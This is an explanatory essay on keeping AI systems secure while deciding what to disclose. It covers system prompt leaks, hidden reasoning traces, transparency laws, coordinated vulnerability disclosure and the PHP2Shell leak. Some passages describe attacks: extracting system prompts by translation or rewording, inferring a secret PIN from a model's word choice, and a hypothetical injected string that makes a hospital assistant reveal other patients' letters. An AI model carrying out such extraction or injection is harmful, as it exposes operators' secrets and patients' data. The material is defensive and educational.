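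Some methods estimate a model's size without using probabilities. Larger models remember famous books better, so Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and used how often they produced the right next word to calculate a minimum size for each model. In one test, on 16 open-weight models that each use only some of their parameters at a time, the minimum was correct for every model. Nikolić also applied the method to 21 closed models from four companies, but nobody outside those companies can check the results. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size in a similar way, using obscure facts. A provider can't easily block such methods without making the model worse at answering ordinary questions.

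Customers can use the same sort of inference to check what they are buying. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a study in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not match those of the version Meta had published.

### System prompts

A system prompt is text that an operator places before every conversation to tell a model how to behave. A hospital's prompt might say, "You help staff draft letters. Never recommend a dose." Many operators keep these prompts secret, partly because good ones take work to write and partly because an attacker who reads one learns which rules to get around.

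System prompts tend to leak because, like anything else in the model's context, they can reappear in an answer. An operator can tell the model not to repeat them, but that instruction is only more text in the prompt, and users may get around it by asking for a translation or a summary, or by repeatedly rewording the request. A filter that blocks exact copies of the prompt will miss a paraphrase.

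Even a model that never repeats a secret may reveal it. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. Researchers put a four-digit PIN in the model's system prompt, asked it about other things, and discarded every answer that contained the PIN, the same digits in another order, or a number that differed by one digit. The PIN still slightly affected the model's choice of words. With about 20 of the remaining answers, the researchers identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, whereas a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

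The researchers used a model's probabilities to test which PIN best explained the answers. An attacker would therefore probably need a copy of the model or a closely related one, which is another reason a parent model's name can be useful. A long random password has too many possible values to test this way, though the model may repeat it in an answer. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary answers can also reveal facts from a user's saved memories. It concludes that training models to refuse and filtering their output are not enough to protect secrets in the context.

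The hospital should therefore put no secrets in a system prompt. If the assistant needs to search a database, separate software should store the password, run the search and return only the results. The prompt can state who may read which notes, but the database has to enforce those permissions.

Once the prompt contains no secrets, publishing it is less risky. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said it hoped publishing them would strengthen trust. Readers can find mistakes in a published prompt and see when its rules change, but they have to trust that the company is using that version. Publishing the prompt also saves attackers the trouble of extracting it.

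### Hidden reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The leading American providers usually hide the trace or show only a summary.

One reason developers hide a model's reasoning traces is to stop rivals from copying the model. A trace is more useful than an answer for training an imitation because it shows how the model broke down a problem and corrected its mistakes. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the traces. It also wanted to check the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, so it could not train the reasoning to be acceptable to users the way it trains answers.

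*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) adds that reasoning traces can reveal how a model's safeguards work. In some cases, the traces also contained dangerous information that the final answer had correctly withheld.

However, hiding a model's reasoning can put the user's own data at risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sending customers their models' reasoning as encrypted blocks of text, which the customers' software returned with the next request. Many programmers posted session logs online that included these blocks. Panfilov and colleagues found a flaw that let them recover the text. In 315,320 blocks from public sites, they found 182 passwords and other credentials, and 367 items of personal data. Some programmers had removed private details from the readable parts of their logs, not knowing that the encrypted blocks also contained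 them. Some of the personal data came from the model's memory of the user rather than from anything the user had typed in that session.

The researchers reported the flaw to the companies and afterwards could no longer carry out the attack. Anyone who posted such logs earlier should still replace the credentials in them, because somebody else may already have read them.

Users also lose a way to check the model's work. If the assistant tells Nadia that two drugs are safe together, the full reasoning might show that it misread a dose, while a summary might leave that step out. She can ask for an explanation, but it may not match how the model reached the answer. Some traces would be too hard to follow to help her, though. For example, GPT-5.5's notes on a programming task include "Need maybe not need," quoted in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a blog post about the paper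 (Willison, 2026).

Outside researchers lose more, because they can't check whether a commercial model's reasoning shows signs of deception or whether the summary omits those signs. They have to study open-weight models or ask the provider for special access.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces probably makes the model harder to copy, but it can't prevent copying, because rivals can still train on the answers. Providers could protect their traces from most copying and still show them to selected researchers under a contract that forbids training on them. The provider would then be choosing its own critics, unless an independent body selected the researchers.

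### Different detail for different users

The NCSC recommends matching the detail of a model's output to each user's role. Someone who only queries the model should get just the answer, unless they need more for their work. An engineer who maintains the model or an administrator investigating a fault may need the exact numbers.

At the hospital, the booking desk might see "scan" or "no scan", and doctors might see low, medium or high risk. A few engineers could see scores to two decimal places, and the software would log each request. For people who need to check the model but are not fully trusted, the NCSC suggests providing graphs or summaries, or values that are less precise or released more slowly. An outside inspector could use a chart of last month's scores to check whether the model had started rating everyone high risk, without seeing any individual patient's score.

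The NCSC also advises making the default setting secure. If new accounts show exact scores until somebody turns them off, some will keep showing them for years.

The NCSC warns that some attacks need only the model's final answer, though these are harder to carry out. The fraudster who wants unnecessary scans could change one measurement at a time until the model's answer changed from "no scan" to "scan". Without scores to show which changes help, the fraudster would need many more queries, most of them about nearly identical patients. The hospital could limit each account's hourly queries and investigate any account that keeps submitting the same patient with slightly different blood results.

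## Deciding what to publish about a system

Restricting a model's answers does little good if the press office explains on a website how the model works. An organisation can prevent this by having someone review material before publication.

### Finding everything that goes out

The NCSC suggests first identifying the types of material that need review. Besides marketing, privacy policies, papers and open source code, the hospital could list model documentation, conference talks and job adverts. Job adverts are easy to forget because their writers may not think of them as technical. If the hospital advertises for an engineer who has fine-tuned a particular open-weight model, readers can guess that its assistant is based on that model. Suppliers often publish case studies about their customers too, so the hospital should cover those in its contracts.

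Code should be checked separately because it can contain passwords. In 2020 an outside researcher got into a code repository belonging to Clearview AI, a face recognition company. The repository was password-protected, but a mistake in its settings let anyone register an account. According to MITRE, the repository contained working credentials and the keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. A review of planned releases would have missed this because Clearview had not meant to publish any of it, so organizations also need to check their repositories' access settings.

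The NCSC recommends seeking views from people with different backgrounds, including machine learning, security, software and the system's subject area. It also says everyone who releases information to the public should know what needs review and how to get it reviewed. Training staff to do this probably matters more than the reviewers' skill, since reviewers can't check an advert that nobody sends them. Reviewers should also answer quickly, or staff will bypass them.

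### Questions for each draft

The NCSC expects a review to cover four questions:

- Does the information match anything attackers have used before?
- Does it match a weakness in this particular system?
- How would publishing it benefit the organisation, the system or the wider community?
- Is the message worth the risk?

To answer the second question, the press office needs help from somebody who knows the system's weaknesses. The last question is often easier than it sounds, because the message usually doesn't need the risky detail. The hospital's advert could ask for "experience of fine-tuning language models" and attract the same engineers. In harder cases, it helps to ask whether attackers would learn the detail anyway and whether a fix exists.

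On what to publish, the NCSC points to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. One of its defences, "Limit Public Release of Information", covers technical information about the AI in an organisation's products and services. The current wording, revised in July 2026, also suggests limiting details such as researchers' names, locations and department structures, since outsiders may be able to infer techniques or datasets from them. A related entry covers data, algorithms, architectures and saved copies of models that are in use or resemble those in use. Taking the advice about names literally could harm an organisation. Researchers want credit for their work, so a hospital that hid its whole AI team would struggle to recruit.

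The attack on Proofpoint's email filter is one of the cases the NCSC tells reviewers to look at. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security collected emails along with the scores the filter had given them. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the ATLAS record, the score they used generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict this score from an email's words. By studying this network on their own computers, they learned what raised the score, then wrote malicious emails that got past the real filter.

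The researchers trained their copy on the product's own scores, although the NCSC describes the attack as based on public information. Reviewing every document Proofpoint published would not have stopped them, so a reviewer should also ask what the product itself sends to outsiders.

Another ATLAS case shows more clearly how a publication can help an attacker. In 2020 a team at Palo Alto Networks used a published academic paper to build a stand-in for the company's own detector of malicious web traffic, then adjusted its test samples until the real detector missed them. But the team had trained the stand-in on data similar to the company's, which might have been hard for an outsider to get.

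### A bank's blog post

Suppose a bank has downloaded an open-weight model and trained it further to spot fraudulent card payments. Its marketing team has drafted a blog post, which the table covers line by line. The bank, the model's name and all the figures are invented, but Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, includes a similar system among its scenarios.

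| Draft | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our new AI checks every card payment in under a second." | Keep | Customers care about delays, and anyone with a card can time a payment |
| "We built it on OpenLedger-7B." | Cut | An attacker could download the parent model and practise on it |
| "It weighs 43 signals, above all the amount, the hour and how long ago you last used the shop." | Blur | A fraudster could imitate a customer's habits |
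| "Payments under £30 to a shop you have used before skip the check." | Cut | A thief could stay within the rule |
| "In tests, it stopped 92 per cent of fraudulent payments." | Keep | Customers learn how well it works, and an average is little help to a thief |
| "It wrongly blocked 1 in 400 honest payments, but 1 in 80 for customers who had recently moved to the country." | Keep | The people affected need to know |
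| "Priya Shah's team in Leeds reviews alerts from 8am to 8pm." | Blur | A caller could pretend to be from the team, and a thief could wait until it goes home |

The bank should cut the whole sentence about the parent model, since customers don't need to know it to use their cards.

Deciding what to publish about the 43 signals is harder. In a case included in ATLAS, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that knowing which features a malware detector used was enough to attack it. But customers may reasonably want to know whether the bank judges them by their age or nationality. The bank could say that the system uses data on how, when and where people pay, and does not use their age, sex or nationality. The bank should check that this is true in practice, because payment habits can reveal such things indirectly. It should also compare the post with its privacy notice, because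 a precise list in either one would reveal the details left out of the other.

Cutting the sentence about small payments does not fix the weakness, because a thief with several stolen cards can discover the rule by trial and error. The bank could instead run the full check on a random fifth of these payments. A thief who made ten of them would then have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of facing at least one check. The random checks would work even if the thief had read about them on the blog.

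The marketing team also wants to cut the line about people who have recently moved to the country, saying that criminals could use it. At most, a criminal might learn to avoid stealing newcomers' cards. The line is much more useful to the newcomers themselves. A newcomer who makes 40 payments a month would have one wrongly blocked about every two months, compared with every ten months for customers overall. Knowing this, they might want to carry a second card, complain or change banks. Cutting the line would spare the bank some complaints without preventing any fraud.

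The published post might read: "Our new AI checks every card payment in under a second. It looks at how, when and where you pay, and does not use your age, sex or nationality. In tests, it stopped 92 per cent of fraudulent payments. It also wrongly blocked 1 in 400 honest payments, and 1 in 80 for customers who had recently moved to the country. We are working to fix this. If we block your payment, call the number on your card and our staff will check it."

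### What leading developers publish

Leading AI developers withhold far more than the bank would. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition but would become more important.

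Since then, the leading American developers have continued to withhold most of these details about their best models while publishing a lot about testing. Major releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI usually come with a system card or model card that describes tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards, and some of the model's known faults. These cards rarely give the number of parameters or list the sources of the training data. Hall and colleagues observe that companies have generally, though not always, preferred to hide how they collect data and train models.

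Developers reveal more when they release a model's parameters, because anyone who downloads the model can examine its architecture. In August 2025 OpenAI described the architecture of its open-weight gpt-oss models, but not that of GPT-5, which it released the same week.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment led by researchers at Stanford, gave companies an average of 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The two scores are not fully comparable because some of the criteria changed. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people used their models. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose much more than most do, although IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

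### Security reasons and commercial reasons

When a company says it is withholding information for security, an outsider can first ask what attack the information would help. If a bank reveals a payment limit, a thief can stay under it. The company's reason is harder to judge when it withholds a list of the websites in a model's training data. An attacker might plant misleading text on those sites before the next model is trained, but copyright owners could also use the list to claim payment. The company might be worried about either or both.

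Finding out who else can see the information also helps show why a company withholds it. A company that worries only about attackers should be willing to show the information to a trustworthy inspector who signs a confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses, it may be trying to avoid criticism. Agreeing is weaker evidence about its motives, because a company that wants to keep the information from rivals could also accept those terms.

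Selective disclosure is another warning sign. If the bank publishes its 92 per cent success rate but withholds the error rate for newcomers from the same tests, security is probably not the reason. Often, though, an outsider can't tell why a detail was withheld, because the same detail can be useful to both attackers and competitors.

### What the law requires companies to publish

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The hospital and the bank are far too small to be covered.

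California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish its intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require them to publish the model's architecture, size or training data. But the framework must cover how they protect unreleased parameters from theft, and too much detail could help a thief.

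Under AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may redact information from what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

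Trade secrets are one of the permitted grounds for redaction, so a company doesn't have to pretend that a commercial secret is a security matter. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that redacted only the unfavorable parts of a test result might break this rule.

SB 53 does not require a developer to send anyone the full version of a redacted document. The state does receive separate summaries of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months, and reports of serious incidents. Both are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish an annual overview of the incidents with identifying details removed.

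The redaction rules in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are almost identical to California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

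The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois tried to solve this with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the law reflects a broader shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

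The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure to the regulator than to the public. Developers of general-purpose models must document the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and computing power, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give a shorter version to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of some open source models are exempt from the documentation duties but must still publish the summary.

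The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how developers can comply. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They also agree to publish summaries of these documents where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

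| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers may leave out of public documents | Who receives the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Nobody automatically |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | Nobody automatically |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same | The auditor |
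| EU AI Act and its code | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The AI Office |

A developer that hides its model's size from the public may still have to reveal it to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential.

### Showing the full version to a few people

Illinois has the most detailed rules for letting outsiders see confidential material. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor sign a confidentiality agreement and read the material on the developer's premises. It can also restrict taking notes and copying or removing documents.

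These precautions make it harder for an attacker to steal the secrets from the auditor. They could also make the audit worse, since an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare two long documents or get a colleague to check a conclusion. The bank could do better by letting its auditor take notes on a computer that never leaves the building.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. Latham & Watkins says the developer must send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says those offices get a copy on request. If Latham & Watkins is right, the auditor may be the only outsider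 who routinely sees the full text.

A company can also give access to researchers who have passed a background check. The bank could let a university team study blocked payments on the bank's computers to find out why the system makes more mistakes with newcomers. The contract should allow the bank to remove details that would help a thief, but not to veto the team's conclusions. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to certain data from the largest online platforms. None of the four AI laws includes a similar right, so researchers depend on companies' goodwill.

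Everyone else should at least learn what kind of information is missing and why. The bank could write, "We have left out one rule about which payments get a full check, because a thief could use it. Our auditor has reviewed the rule." A thief learns very little from this, but customers know what to ask about. If the bank wrote only "We have omitted some details for security reasons," customers wouldn't know what to question, and the bank could use the same sentence to hide its error rate for newcomers.

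### Whether auditors can replace public scrutiny

An obvious objection is that the developer chooses its own auditor. Illinois bars the two from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. An auditor with few possible clients also has a reason not to upset them.

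The audit may also be too narrow. Latham & Watkins describes it as a check on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer could follow a weak framework and pass. An independent researcher who read the same framework might say it was weak, and might also find a problem the auditor had not thought to look for.

Defenders of audits can reply that if the rule about small payments has to stay secret, the public cannot scrutinise it, and without an auditor nobody would. Public scrutiny is also unreliable, whereas an auditor has to read the whole document and sign the findings. Outsiders can then criticise both the published report and the auditor's methods.

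The reply is convincing for details that would help an attacker, but it does not justify keeping a system's effects on people confidential. Customers whose payments the bank blocks know things an auditor might miss, such as whether anyone answers the phone. However, they can't tell whether they are part of a pattern unless the bank publishes its error rates.

Letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor would partly answer the objection. The EU comes closer to this than Illinois, because the AI Office can read the documents itself and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The office needs enough skilled staff to do this well, and they would be hard to hire because AI companies want the same people.

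## Disclosing a newly found weakness

Auditors and outside researchers sometimes find weaknesses that a developer doesn't know about, and then have to decide whom to tell.

Suppose Leila, a doctoral student, is testing an open-weight model on her own computer. She finds that hiding an odd string of words in a referral letter makes the model add details from other patients' letters to its reply. The string also works on commercial models from three companies. The hospital fine-tuned its assistant from the open-weight model, so the assistant is probably vulnerable too.

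Leila could publish everything immediately, which is known as full disclosure. This would warn every hospital on the same day, but attackers could use the string before anybody has a defence. If she never published, somebody else could still find the flaw, and other developers would learn nothing from her finding.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it immediately. The researcher who finds the flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after a delay. Full disclosure, which means publishing immediately, makes more sense if attackers are already exploiting the flaw or if the developers ignore the report.

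### From the first email to publication

Leila should first tell everyone who can fix the flaw, which means the developer of the open-weight model, the three companies and any affected operators she knows of, such as the hospital. If she can't work out whom to contact, she can ask a coordinating body such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports on to the companies concerned.

Next, Leila sends proof. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where they were, since local laws differ. "Claude" alone could mean many versions, used through a website, an API or another company's product. A model's answers also vary, so she should run the attack many times, using invented patients, and report that it worked in, say, 37 of 100 attempts.

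A good demonstration matters more now that AI tools produce so many reports. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the security team for PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, judges a report only after a member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. Between July and October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

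Leila should also say in her first email when she intends to publish, because without a date developers can keep putting the work off. Hall and colleagues say the right delay depends on the context. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, but Microsoft took almost five months to finish fixing EchoLeak. Leila could offer 90 days and say that she will publish sooner if attackers start using the string, and might wait longer if a fix is nearly ready.

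When she publishes, she should explain which models are affected, how she tested them and what operators can do. She can leave out the exact string if many hospitals are still exposed.

Finally, once the developers have confirmed the flaw, she should delete any real data she obtained. The researchers who extracted the final layers of two OpenAI models did this. There is also some evidence she should never save. If a model produces sexual images of children, keeping one as proof may be a crime whatever her intentions. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave any guidance on this.

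### Why an AI flaw is harder to fix than a bug

Unlike most software bugs, the flaw Leila found may have no complete fix. The developer can block the string she reports, but an attacker may find another that works. Training the model to ignore such strings takes longer, may make it worse at other tasks, and could still miss some variants. The most dependable fix may be to stop the assistant from reading more than one patient's letters at a time, and only the hospital can do that.

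This makes it hard to say when Leila should stop waiting. If she waited for a complete fix, she might never publish. She and the developers could instead agree on a target, for example that neither her string nor 50 reworded versions of it should work more than once in 100 attempts. If the developers miss the target, she could still publish at the deadline and include advice on limiting what an assistant can read.

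The developer of an open-weight model cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. It can release a better version and ask operators to switch, but a hospital that has fine-tuned the old version, for example, would have to repeat its fine-tuning and safety tests.

Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports do not normally share them with others, so a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to report it to each company. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send reports to organisations that subscribe to a subject. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency could subscribe to reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity.

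Companies may also disagree about whose flaw it is, or whether it is a flaw. The hospital could blame the model, while the model's developer could blame the hospital for giving the model too many letters. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 64 per cent of the vendors had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18 per cent explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to recognise them. Many companies that build applications on those models had only generic policies, which is unfortunate because these companies often decide what data a model can reach.

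### Where to send a report, and the legal risk

Longpre and colleagues compared what 12 reporting systems asked for. The table shows six of these systems and FLARE-AI, which the researchers designed to connect them.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
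| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

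Of the 12 existing reporting systems, three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues think this is one reason people post jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on social media instead of reporting them.

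With FLARE-AI, Leila would fill in one form. Her first answers would determine which questions came next. She could send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and databases, or download it and send it herself. The researchers designed FLARE-AI after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Sending one report to many organisations saves work but makes a leak more likely. If 30 organisations each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45 per cent (1 − 0.98³⁰). Leila might therefore send the string only to those who can block it, and give everyone else a general description.

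By testing commercial models, Leila may also have broken their terms of service, and a company could close her account or sue her. Hall and colleagues note that unclear and inconsistent policies still put AI researchers at risk. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends a safe harbour, meaning a promise to protect researchers who follow agreed rules in good faith. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue. One company's promise would not bind the other two, so a flaw that affects many vendors is especially risky to investigate.

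### Publishing only part of a finding

Researchers can warn people about an attack without releasing a working tool. Li did this in a study of how AI agents identify anonymous writers. Lermen and colleagues did the same in a later study, where they described the attack in general terms and gave its success rates and costs, but withheld the agent, the exact prompts and its tool settings.

Withholding the prompt probably delayed unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, since a competent programmer could write a similar one. Publishing the weakness was still worthwhile, because forum users and organisations about to release interviews cannot guard against a danger they have never heard of. However, without the prompt, other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly to check the result.

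If Leila withholds her whole report, she can still prove later that she had it. She can run the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, and publish the code. SHA-256, a common function, produces a 256-bit code. Changing one letter of the report would give a completely different code, and nobody has publicly shown how to find two files with the same code. If she posts the code on a public website in March and the report in June, anyone can recalculate the code from the report and confirm that she had exactly that report in March.

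She should add a long random number to the file before calculating the code. Otherwise, if the report were a single sentence naming one of 400 models, a reader could calculate the codes for all 400 possible sentences and see which matched. She later publishes the random number with the report.

A hash does not show that a report is true, and it can mislead people about what the author knew. In 2007, Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger made 12 documents with the same hash, each predicting a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They published the hash as if they had made only one prediction. The hashes could match because they used MD5, an older hash function with known weaknesses. Even with SHA-256, someone could post the hashes of 12 different predictions and later reveal only the correct one.

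### The PHP leak of October 2026

Coordinated disclosure depends on a flaw staying secret until the fix is ready. AI tools make this less likely because they help more people find the same flaw. Two flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, show how hard it has become to keep such a secret. Both were in general software, not in an AI model.

The flaws let an attacker without an account run programs on some servers that use PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that they had been there for more than a decade. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it at the time. Each proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team, which decided by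 consensus, could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months.

On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack on PHP, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem the same day. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, which makes the coincidence less surprising. But Wiz, another security company, reported further ways to attack PHP less than two weeks later, and there was no reason to think that only friendly researchers were looking for weaknesses.

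If AI tools help attackers find a flaw faster, a delay of the same length carries more risk. Suppose an attacker has a 3 per cent chance of finding the flaw in any given week. Over ten weeks, about as long as PHP needed to prepare its fix after August, the chance is 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 9 per cent, the ten-week chance rises to 61 per cent. To bring the risk back to 26 per cent, the developers would have to finish the fix in just over three weeks.

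In the end, the secret got out through people who already knew it. The table gives the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the problem |
| 17 October | First attempted attack, according to disputed reports |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identification numbers begin circulating online |
| 20 October, 21:57 | A security company's decoy servers receive a request that looks like an attack |
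| 21 October | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases the fix early, and PHP then releases it to everyone |

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and helped people trying to build their own versions of the attack. PHP moved its release a day earlier but could not release any sooner because it was still packaging the fix.

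Chainguard had received the fix in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. By releasing the fix early, it let attackers study the fix to find the flaws while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not withstand scrutiny.

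The evidence is mixed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release. The decoy servers described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the release, and about seven hours after the identification numbers began to circulate, but they could not show whether the attack would have worked. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, they were a reason to release the fix to everyone sooner, and Chainguard could have pressed PHP to do that.

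At the end of October, Whittaker concluded that website owners had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking. But many servers remain exposed. Greig cites an analysis that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP that no longer receive updates, and an estimate from Cisco that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the fix. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

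### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December

Some flaws take far longer to fix than PHP's. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

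They did recommend moving to the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. These use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The case for withholding the methods is strong. No patch can repair the mathematics, so every organisation has to replace the affected algorithms, and even two of the richest AI companies need months to do it. If they published a working attack now, criminals could use it long before most hospitals had switched. Naming the algorithms would help attackers less, but they would know where to look, and they may soon have models that can work out the methods.

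In July, Anthropic published two attacks of this kind in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other was against a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

Publishing also let other people check the work. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. A subtler result, such as the one on AES, may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Outsiders cannot check the December findings in either of these ways.

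Withholding the names of the algorithms also makes it harder for defenders to plan. A hospital with 200 systems to update doesn't know which are most exposed, so for now it can only update them in order of importance. Vague warnings can also cause alarm. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), conflicting warnings had unsettled markets for a week before the statement came out.

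In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose attacks on systems in use, particularly when defenders need time, but she argues against slowing the research itself. She makes the usual case for open study and adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. A government that stopped its own researchers might learn of the next weakness later than its enemies. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

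Anthropic and OpenAI quote Goldwasser's argument with approval and announce no pause in research in their statement. However, they are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which honest cryptographers also do. If the safeguards block all users, the companies' own staff will still be able to look for weaknesses with the best tools, but most university researchers will not. Giving vetted cryptographers access would reduce this problem.

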